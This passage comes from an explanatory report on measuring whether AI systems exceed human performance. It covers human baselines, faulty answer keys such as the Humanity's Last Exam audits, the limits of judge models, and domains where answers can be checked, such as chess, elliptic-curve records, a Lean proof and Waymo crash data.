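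Even the good ICAR result covers only extrapolation from part of a sample to the whole sample. Nobody can check extrapolation to the world's population in the same way, because no random sample of humanity has taken these tests. One model's estimates for the world differed from the actual ICAR results by 17 points on average, and another's by 34, so the two models' estimates must differ from each other by at least about 17 points on average.

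A worldwide baseline would also be a low bar for a superhuman claim. Romero and colleagues note that the world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which makes "human level" easier to reach than it would be with a baseline of educated, healthy adults. Their scale is more useful for comparing abilities or groups of people. It can't be used to locate the best experts, because school surveys and short reasoning tests contain few questions that only an expert could answer.

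### Doctors without their usual resources

In 2025 Microsoft reported that an AI system had correctly diagnosed 85.5% of difficult medical cases, compared with 20% for experienced doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which turned 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case supplies the results. The exercise ends with a single diagnosis, which counts as correct if it is close enough to the published one that treatment would be largely the same.

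The human side consisted of 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had no time limit but were asked to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Their average score was 19.9%, and the highest was 41%.

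Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play five doctors who debate what to do next. With OpenAI's o3 as that model, a version that spent less on tests than the doctors did scored 79.9%. The 85.5% came from a version that combined the answers of several such panels. Without the panel, o3 scored 78.6%. The AI systems worked on all 304 cases and the doctors only on the newest 56, but this did not favour the AI, which tended to do better on those 56.

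Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* called the 21 doctors "experts". Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had cut the doctors off from textbooks and colleagues, which no real practice would do. Nori and colleagues banned searching because the cases and their answers are online. They acknowledge that doctors normally use such resources, and that a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. They also ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The version that scored 85.5% pools several simulated panels, while each human score comes from one doctor working alone.

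### When a rough baseline is enough

These problems matter little if the model's lead is larger than any gain people would get from a fairer test. Even when the gap is 60 points, we need some idea of how large that gain could be to know whether the lead is larger.

Underestimating human performance weakens a claim that a model is ahead of humans, but not a claim that humans are ahead. In the ARC-AGI results that LeGris and colleagues published in 2024, the better of the two AI systems they compared with people scored 42% on the evaluation puzzles with two attempts, against 60.2% for the average worker. Better-paid or more motivated people would probably have scored higher and widened the gap.

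*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, roughly measures how much the missing resources help with diagnosis. Twenty clinicians read written reports of 302 cases from the same journal and listed possible diagnoses unaided. Some then revised their lists using search engines and standard medical references. The correct diagnosis came first on 15.9% of the unaided lists and 24.3% of the lists revised with these resources. Google's model, AMIE, put it first 29.2% of the time. The resources cut AMIE's lead from 13 percentage points to 5, so reporting only the unaided score would have greatly exaggerated that lead.

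Microsoft's gap is too large for search to close. In Google's study, search raised the clinicians' accuracy by about half. A similar gain would take Microsoft's doctors from 20% to about 30%, and the best of them from 41% to about 63%, still well short of the system's 80%. This estimate is rough, because Google's clinicians saw the whole case and did not have to decide which tests to order. But search would have to help several times as much to close the gap for the average doctor. The result is strong evidence that Microsoft's system beats a generalist working alone on published puzzle cases, with or without a search engine.

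It is much weaker evidence that the system beats the best experts. The gain from search does not show how a cancer specialist would do on the cancer cases, or a neurologist on the neurological ones. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison. Its system, CaBot, wrote discussions of cases from the same series, and five internal medicine physicians compared them with the expert discussions the journal had originally published. The physicians did not know which was which, and guessed wrong or were unsure in 46 of 62 trials. They also rated the discussions of 22 cases for quality, and CaBot's scored higher on all four measures, including the overall quality of the diagnosis and the use of citations. But these were generalists' ratings of written arguments, not a count of correct diagnoses. A direct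 test would give Microsoft's 56 cases to teams that include the relevant specialists, with their usual resources but no access to the published answers.

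## When the answer key or the judge is weaker than the system

Even a fair comparison between doctors and a model needs a correct answer key. The harm from a faulty key depends on how many mistakes it contains and whether the system also makes mistakes on the same questions.

### How a faulty key makes improvement look like decline

Take a test of yes/no questions with a key that is right 84% of the time. Suppose a system is right wherever the key is right, and on some of the other questions too. It agrees with the key on the first 84%. On the remaining 16% the key is wrong, and because there are only two possible answers, the system loses a point each time it is right. If its true accuracy is *a*, this happens on *a* − 0.84 of all questions, so its measured score is

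1 − (*a* − 0.84).

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 16% of questions, and a system errs only by giving the same wrong answers as the key. At a true accuracy of 90% the system scores 94%, and at 100% it scores 84%, so every improvement lowers its score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such a key ranks any group of systems like this in reverse order of accuracy.

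If the system's mistakes are instead independent of the key's, the system and the key agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives a score of 0.84*a* + 0.16(1 − *a*), or 0.16 + 0.68*a*.

| True accuracy | Score if the system is right wherever the key is | Score if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 100% | 73% |
| 90% | 94% | 77% |
| 95% | 89% | 81% |
| 100% | 84% | 84% |

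If the answer key's mistakes are independent of the systems' mistakes, the scores are too low, but better systems still score higher. On yes/no questions, this holds for any key that is right more than half the time. Dorner and colleagues tested models on MMLU with a key that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise, and it still ranked the models in almost exactly their true order. But mistakes in the key also shrink the gaps between systems. On a yes/no test, a 60% key shrinks a true gap of five points to one, so detecting the gap takes far more questions.

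Which case is more realistic depends on why the key is wrong. Typing errors and lapses of attention occur more or less at random. But if the key is wrong because the question is hard, weaker systems will probably get it wrong too, and only the strongest will answer correctly and lose the point. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research on image classifiers and similar programs, which found that the better of two programs rarely fails on a question that the worse one gets right.

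The researchers also tested answer keys written by AI models. They used GPT-4's MMLU answers, 84% of which are correct, to grade Claude Sonnet and a series of invented models made by replacing some of Claude's wrong answers with right ones. This key badly distorted the ranking. In a more realistic test, they graded the ten best models on a public leaderboard using answers from Llama-3 70B, 79% of which are correct. The order was heavily scrambled, though not fully reversed.

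A system may also have learned the same mistakes that are in the answer key. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) explains how a model trained to imitate people can outperform them. For example, averaging many people's answers cancels out individual slips, and a model can answer each question as the relevant specialist would. But averaging does not remove a mistake that most people share. If the key contains the same mistake, a model that repeats it outscores one that corrects it, as with the imagined chess program that copied the grandmasters. Cunningham concluded that where human labels serve as the ground truth, we would not know when computers pass us.

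He makes an exception for tasks where human opinion is the ground truth. A sentence means roughly what the average reader takes it to mean, so a system can be more consistent than individual readers but can't discover a meaning that all of them missed.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and it went to review only if the models failed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts produced a question that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed these questions, but the organisers did not expect them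 to verify every solution in full.

A benchmark that keeps only the questions that models are marked wrong on also selects for questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and models can solve 80% of the other 970. Only 194 of those 970 pass the filter, but all 30 faulty questions may pass, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions would then rise from 3% to 13%.

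In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI-backed analysis to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the questions had incorrect or misleading answers, according to published literature. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions in response.

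Phan and colleagues give lower figures. Before release, they paid for two audits of 200 questions each, and removed or revised questions with the kinds of problem found in the first. After the second, they estimated that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions. A later review put the figure at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. That rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as faulty. Phan and colleagues argue for using several reviewers because sometimes only one knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some questions also draw on contributors' own laboratory work, which outsiders cannot easily look up. An expert who disagrees with the key may therefore be wrong, and reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer.

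After the release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors, and they plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, is a more thorough repair. Specialists examined all 2,500 questions, and AI models attempted each one eight times as a cross-check. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so they do not affect scores.

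One faulty question concerned a technique in which a small, fast AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often a model playing both roles would accept its own words. The correct theoretical answer is "always", but the answer key gave "less than always", on the grounds that computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles.

The table shows accuracy on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

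| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
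| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gains on the full test are about a quarter as large as those on the changed questions. This implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a flaw in the wording or the answer, more than the organisers' figure of 15.4%. The models kept their overall order, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the changed questions.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. Models helped to flag suspicious questions and propose repairs, so the specialists who made the final decisions may have leaned towards the models' answers. Clearer wording can also make a question easier. Still, the models' confidence supports the view that many answers marked wrong were correct. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28.

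As with ImageNet, the answer key could be repaired because a closer look was enough to find the right answers. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in fields where experts can reliably settle disputes, and 689 questions still remained uncertain. If 18% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 82%. A score well above that would be a bad sign, because the system would have to be reproducing the key's mistakes, perhaps after seeing the published answers in training.

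### Why a judge's agreement rate is not enough

Many tasks, such as writing an essay or a helpful reply, have no answer key, so developers often have a judge model grade the output. Judge models are cheap, but they have known biases, such as favouring their own answers or longer ones. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers with equal content and chose the more elaborate one every time.

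Dorner and colleagues define judge bias as the judge's average score for a system minus the system's true average score. Suppose the true score is *b*, and the judge accepts a share *p* of the right answers and rejects a share *q* of the wrong ones. The judge bias is then

(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*,

the share of all answers that it wrongly accepts minus the share that it wrongly rejects. If the bias were the same for every system, the ranking would still be correct. But the bias can differ between systems, for instance because a stronger system gives more correct answers that the judge cannot follow.

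A judge can agree often with human experts, which is the evidence developers usually cite in its defense, and still score a worse system above a better one. Suppose a judge agrees with the ground truth on 90% of answers from each of two systems. The first system is right 85% of the time, and all the judge's errors are rejections of right answers, so it scores 75%. The second is right 70% of the time, and all the errors are acceptances of wrong answers, so it scores 80%.

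An agreement rate of *r* allows a bias of up to 1 − *r* in either direction, so two systems are guaranteed to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, judge models agree with experts about 85% of the time, which guarantees the order only for gaps above 30 points. The best models often differ by a few points or less, and guaranteeing the order of two models that are two points apart would take agreement above 99%. These are worst cases, and most judges will do better, but in practice judge models did not consistently preserve the order of the best systems on MT-Bench.

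High agreement with the correct grades can be worthless. If a system is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random, the judge's grades will be correct for about 90% of answers. The judge has no bias, but its grades contain no information about which answers are right.

### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the expert work

The obvious remedy is to measure the bias on a sample that experts have checked and then subtract it. Suppose a judge grades a large number *N* of answers, and experts establish the ground truth for a further *n* that the judge also grades. Writing *g* for the judge's grade and *s* for the true one, both 0 or 1, the corrected estimate is

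(1/*N*) Σ *g*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ⱼ − *g*ⱼ).

Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample graded by experts to correct a judge's score. For example, a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. On 200 others it accepts 78%, while experts find 84% correct. The judge was six points too harsh on the sample, so the estimated share of correct answers among the 10,000 is 86%. The method is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, however poor the judge is.

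It still needs experts. Grading another million answers makes the first average more precise, but the correction still depends on the 200. Dorner and colleagues use a refined version that gives the judge less weight when its grades are less informative. With unlimited judge grades, this version is as precise as having

1/(1 − ρ²)

times as many expert labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. A correlation of 0.5 makes each expert label worth 1.33 labels, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it worth 5.3. They prove that no unbiased method can do better if the experts label a random sample and the method uses only the grades, without modelling the questions themselves.

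Their main theorem covers a judge whose agreement with the ground truth is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true score. On yes/no questions, this means the judge is no more accurate than the system. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

Suppose a system answers 95% of questions correctly and the judge misjudges 5% of its answers. In the most helpful case, the judge catches every wrong answer, so all its mistakes are rejections of right ones. Out of every 1,000 answers, it then rejects 50 wrong ones and 50 right ones. A rejection is equally likely to be the system's mistake or the judge's, and only an expert can tell which. If experts check 1,000 random answers, combining their labels with the judge's verdicts gives an estimate of the system's error rate with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points,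 compared with 0.69 from the expert labels alone. Without the judge, experts would need to label about 1,900 answers to get the same precision.

An evaluator who already knew that this judge never accepts a wrong answer could send only the rejected answers to experts and need far fewer expert labels. But establishing that would require expert labels on the accepted answers. The limit is also higher for better judges. With a judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the system, each expert label could at best be as informative as ten without the judge.

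Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving in several experiments with models available in 2024. On MMLU, they used one model's answers as the key for grading another. The saving stayed below a factor of two, and often well below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. This was true even in many cases that the theorem does not cover, such as GPT-4 judging the weaker Llama-3 70B. Using a judge's probability for each answer instead of its single choice increased the saving, but it stayed below a factor of two when Llama-3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. When they analyzed each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, the saving never exceeded a factor of two with GPT-4 judging two stronger models, and exceeded it in only six subjects with Claude judging the weaker GPT-4.

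On MT-Bench, human experts and GPT-4 judged the same pairs of replies from six chatbots. GPT-4's best possible gain was close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. The models in these experiments are now old, but the theorem does not depend on the choice of models.

It also applies to human graders, including crowd workers and the weaker graders in experiments on supervising stronger systems. This matters for superhuman claims because the method still needs some correct labels, even if it halves the number required. If the system is better than every available expert, the experts are the weaker judge. Their labels can show how far a judge model departs from expert opinion, but not how accurate that opinion is.

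### Attempts to get more out of imperfect judges

Several researchers looked for ways around these limits in 2026. The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so one option is to accept a little bias in return for less random error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a system's failure rate together with the judge's error rates. If a judge flags 12% of all answers, and it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers, the true failure rate is about 8%. If it wrongly flags only 2% of good answers, the same 12% implies a failure rate of about 11%. With few expert labels, the estimated error rates can drift to implausible values, so Shen and colleagues restrict them to a range calculated from the labelled answers.

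The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treats answers differently depending on the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. A 30% reduction has about the same effect as collecting 40% more expert labels, which is a useful but modest gain. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

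This method uses human labels as the truth, and so does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which treats judging as a classical measurement-error problem. That is reasonable for most current uses of judge models, but when the system being judged is superhuman, the human labels may themselves be wrong.

Xu and colleagues ask when it is possible to remove a judge's bias at all. They study judges that compare two answers at a time and favour elaborate ones. In the usual statistical model, the chance that the judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends on

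(θ*ₐ* − θ*ᵦ*) + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ),

where θ is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is brief, and *c* is the judge's preference for elaboration. If we add some amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract it from *c*, the total stays the same. No number of comparisons can therefore show whether the judge likes elaborate answers because they are better or just because they are elaborate. In 48 sets of real comparisons, collecting 26 times as much data gave no information about this.

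Methods that claim to remove the bias rely on an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average. If good answers do tend to be more elaborate, the correction can make the ranking worse. Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to apply a correction only if it improves agreement with a few trusted labels. With at least ten labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 decisions, and they put the true rate of such mistakes at no more than 6%. The other is to show the judge a brief and an elaborate version of the same content. Since the quality is the same, any preference the judge shows must come from the presentation.

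Researchers tested the correction on 15 judge models, using sets of 30 answers built from statements known to be true or false. With the correction, five of the cheaper judges found an additional 20 to 32% of the five best answers. It made no difference for the leading models, because they already showed little bias toward elaborate answers. But a judge without this bias can still misjudge whether a claim is true, and rewriting the claim at two lengths does not correct that error.

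Giving the judge tools addresses this problem more directly. An ordinary judge model sees only the answer and whatever material comes with it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a review of judges that gather their own evidence, points out that this may not be enough to tell whether a program runs or a medical dose matches current guidance. Such a judge may also penalise a valid new approach because it is unfamiliar. A judge with tools can run the program or look up the guidance before deciding.

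This approach is promising because the factor-two limit holds only when judging is about as hard as doing the task. Running a program is much easier than writing it, and in some domains a mechanical check removes the need for a human answer key. But the survey compared five such judges on three shared benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly measure agreement with preferences, so finding better evidence may raise a judge's score only slightly.

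How much tools help also depends on what evidence exists. A judge that looks up the prescribing guidance can find that a system's recommended dose differs from it, but not which one is wrong.

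## Which domains allow superhuman performance to be checked

Some fields offer better evidence of superhuman performance than written guidance does. A field is checkable if some procedure can show that an answer is right even when no person could have produced it. In chess, for example, an arbiter can confirm checkmate without understanding the moves that led to it.

Few fields are wholly checkable or wholly uncheckable. The table sorts tasks by the best check available for them.

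| Best available check | What it establishes | Cost and delay | Single decisions or averages | How far above human level it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contest with a winner | Which side is stronger under the rules | Cheap, minutes to hours per game | Whole games, rarely single moves | No limit while strong opponents exist |
| A proof that comes with the answer | That this answer is right | Cheap once the answer is in checkable form | Single answers | No limit |
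| A later event | Whether the prediction came true | Follow-up of every case, for months or decades | Single yes-or-no predictions, but probabilities only on average | No fixed limit |
| A trial | Which way of deciding works better | Expensive, often years | Averages | As far as people will follow the advice |
| Other people's agreement | How well the answer matches expert opinion | Hours of expert time | Single judgments | Up to what experts can recognise as better |

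### Contests with a winner

A win at chess does not show that any particular move was right, since the opponent may have missed the winner's mistakes. But individual moves can be checked in endings with seven or fewer pieces, because computers have solved all of these positions and anyone can look up whether a move wins, draws or loses.

Games against people show beyond doubt that chess engines are stronger, but the size of their lead is less certain. Suppose one engine is rated 400 points above another, which is rated 400 points above the world champion. Under the Elo formula, the stronger engine leads the champion by 800 points, and the champion's expected score against it is about 0.01 per game. If the true lead were 1,000 points, the expected score would be about 0.003. The champion would have to play hundreds of games, and lose nearly all of them, before the results could distinguish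 an 800-point lead from a 1,000-point one. In practice, the estimate comes from games between engines and assumes that leads add up along a chain of opponents.

The rules of the contest also have to determine the winner without relying on human judgment. A trial lawyer wins by convincing a judge or jury, so a system that won more cases than any lawyer would have shown superhuman persuasion, but not necessarily superhuman legal judgment. Lukas Finnveden makes the general point in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true.

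### Answers that carry their own proof

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and mathematicians look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are both fractions. For example, *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. A standard rule turns that solution into infinitely many others, such as *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000. The curve's rank, which is 1 here, is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all the rest, apart from at most finitely many.

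High-rank curves are extremely rare. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* recounts the search for them. The mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and 18 years later he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell of Anthropic announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the old record in days. By November, searchers had searched an estimated 10 billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32.

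Checking such a record takes almost no effort compared with finding it. The discoverers publish the curve with 32 solutions, and anyone can put the numbers into the equation to check that they are solutions, then run a standard calculation to confirm that they are independent. This proves only that the curve's rank is at least 32. The curve might have a 33rd independent solution that nobody has found, and mathematicians do not know whether ranks have an upper limit.

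A puzzle in cryptography had an answer of the same kind. ECDSA is a widely used standard for digital signatures, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2000. It relies on elliptic curves derived from "seeds", long numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. Some people suspected the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best earlier theory was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had scrambled a joke phrase along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" to produce the seeds.

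Claude found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the procedure. It starts the generator with the time in seconds, tries each 20-byte block of output as a seed and rejects those that don't produce a valid curve. The seed of P-256, one of the standard curves, is the 1,842nd block when the generator is started with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

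A match like that cannot be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and every seed Valsorda lists lies within the first 7,026 blocks from its starting time. That gives roughly 4 × 10¹¹ candidates out of about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds of this length, so the chance of matching a given seed by luck is less than one in 10³⁶. People can therefore accept the answer without trusting Claude or understanding how it reached the answer.

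Valsorda's listing has 21 seeds that pass the known tests, but only ten were published, and he found no good explanation for the choice. He calculated that even if the NSA could have chosen any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. Cryptographers had earlier described a way to exploit 70 bits, and Valsorda concludes that the discovery rules out that method.

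### What the Lean proof covers

Most theorems can't be checked by plugging a number into an equation. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A smooth match must be smooth in both directions. The function *y* = *x*³ matches the number line to itself continuously but not smoothly, because its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero.

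One counterexample would refute the conjecture, but recognising one is difficult because it requires ruling out every possible smooth matching between the new space and the sphere. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for both spaces if a smooth matching exists. If it differs between them, no such matching exists.

OpenAI released a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from stated definitions and axioms. Lean applies the same rules to every step, including those no person would have thought of. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the checker accepted the proof with only Lean's standard axioms and no gaps. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. If the definition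 of "smooth" were wrong, the proof would be valid but would prove something else. But reading the statement and its definitions takes far less work than following the proof.

The certificate covers only one theorem, that a counterexample exists. OpenAI's six accompanying papers also argue, among other things, that there are infinitely many such spaces, but Lean did not check that claim. The lead paper also reaches the counterexample differently, using an invariant derived from a theory called Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof relies on counting objects called monopoles.

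In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was particularly excited by the Khovanov argument, having helped to develop its tools. The argument had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", Morrison joked, before setting up a project to write one. The conjecture is false whether or not that project succeeds. As the project shows, most of the work in this kind of check is translating the argument into a form the computer accepts. Once someone or something has done that, the check itself takes little computation.

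### Predictions that time settles

If a model reports a cancer that no radiologist can see on a scan, and a tumour becomes visible a year later, that is evidence that the model was right. It isn't conclusive for a single patient, because the cancer may have started after the scan, or the model may flag so many people that some are bound to fall ill.

Following a group of patients gives much stronger evidence. Suppose radiologists declare 10,000 scans clear, and 50 of the patients are found to have cancer within a year. The model had flagged 200 of the scans. Random flagging would have included about one of the 50 patients. If the model flagged 30 of them, then 15% of the flagged patients developed cancer, compared with 0.2% of the rest, and the model is almost certainly detecting something that the radiologists missed. The other 170 flagged patients may be false alarms or may have slow-growing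 tumours, which only longer follow-up can reveal.

Most of the work is keeping track of people after doctors have told them they are well. This doesn't get harder as the model improves, so this kind of check is one of the few in medicine that could measure performance far above that of the best doctors.

Waiting for outcomes is less helpful when the predictions are probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is not wrong if the day stays dry, so only a long series of forecasts can show whether the probabilities were good. Results also come too late when outcomes take years to observe. A ten-year outcome study of a 2026 model would end in 2036, after the model had gone out of use.

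People may also act on a prediction in a way that prevents anyone from checking it. If doctors respond to the model's warning with a preventive drug and no cancer appears, nobody can tell whether the drug worked or the warning was false. A biopsy, by contrast, would give them an answer sooner than waiting.

### Advice that only a trial can test

When a patient takes one drug, we never see what would have happened on the other, so the outcome cannot establish whether the choice was right. Researchers can instead run a trial that randomly assigns patients to the AI system's recommendations or to their doctors' usual choices, then compare the two groups. Such a trial can show that the system's choices are better on average, but not which individual choices were good.

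Trials need more patients when the improvement is small. Suppose 10% of patients die under the doctors' choices and 8% would die under the system's. A trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the system would cut deaths only to 9%, each group needs about 13,500. Trials are also slow. Liang (2026) notes in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that even if an AI agent designed a perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years.

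A trial also requires people who are willing to follow the advice. In Manheim's example of the rejected drug, an ethics committee would probably refuse to let the doctors test it. A trial can measure superhuman advice that looks reasonable or at least harmless to experts, but it can't easily test advice that looks dangerous to them, which may be where a superhuman system differs most from a good doctor.

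Driverless cars are the largest test of this kind so far, although nobody assigned the journeys at random. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The cars drove 271 million miles, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

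*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the direction of this result. It compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Because companies must report minor incidents that a person would never mention to the police, the researchers read the descriptions of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that only 22% were, or might have been, worth a police report. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than people did. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The 68% figure does not conflict with the 82% figure, because the first counts crashes worth reporting to the police and the second counts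 crashes with injuries. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading the descriptions by hand will become unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

The average also combines very different results from individual cities. In the same study, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). None of these figures can show whether the car braked at the right moment on a particular street.

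Rare events take even longer to measure. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* was, by its own account, the first study of past driving data to reach statistical conclusions about a driverless system's more serious crashes, and it used data from 56.7 million miles. By March 2026, the total had reached about 221 million miles, and Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. That implies about three such crashes instead of 50, so two more would have lowered the reduction to 90%.

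These numbers don't show that the cars are better than the best human drivers. Waymo compares its cars with an average crash rate for human drivers, which includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober professional with a clean record might also crash far less often than average. To compare the cars with such drivers, researchers would need crash rates for a large group of these drivers on the same streets.

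Manheim calls the cars superhumanly safe but points out that we would not notice if they became much better. They obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds. He also doubts that we could identify cars that avoid accidents other drivers cause. The crash data may help a little here. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure suggests that the way a car drives can prevent some crashes that other drivers' mistakes would otherwise cause.

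### Judgments that people check against one another

Benchmarks in law usually turn expert opinion into a marking scheme. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, describes APEX-Agents, which has tasks in corporate law, management consulting and investment banking. In one kind of task, the system must decide whether a customer's data breach violated EU data-protection law. A judge model marks the answer against a detailed list, and the system loses a point if it doesn't address a particular clause of the contract. Burnham finds this kind of grading believable. But a high score shows only that the system identified what the lawyers who wrote the list thought it should, not that it understood the law better than they did.

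Experts can sometimes recognise work they could not have produced. A lawyer may read a brief, see that its argument is better than any she had thought of, and change her mind. Expert agreement can therefore measure performance somewhat above the best expert's own. It stops working when no available reader can tell a good argument from a persuasive bad one.

Superhuman performance is even harder to check in philosophy. Suppose a system produces an argument that a widely accepted moral principle is mistaken, and nearly every philosopher who reads it rejects it. The argument may be wrong, or the philosophers may have missed something. Even if most philosophers came to accept the argument fifty years later, they could be mistaken. Researchers can check the system's answers for contradictions, but consistent answers can still be false.

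It matters whether a question has an answer independent of what people think. If a good contract clause is one that experienced lawyers approve of, their agreement is the ground truth, just as agreement among speakers determines what a sentence means. Superhuman moral judgment is possible if moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, but nobody has a procedure for confirming it.

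### How published classifications differ

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks by whether the input contains enough information to fix the right output. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*),

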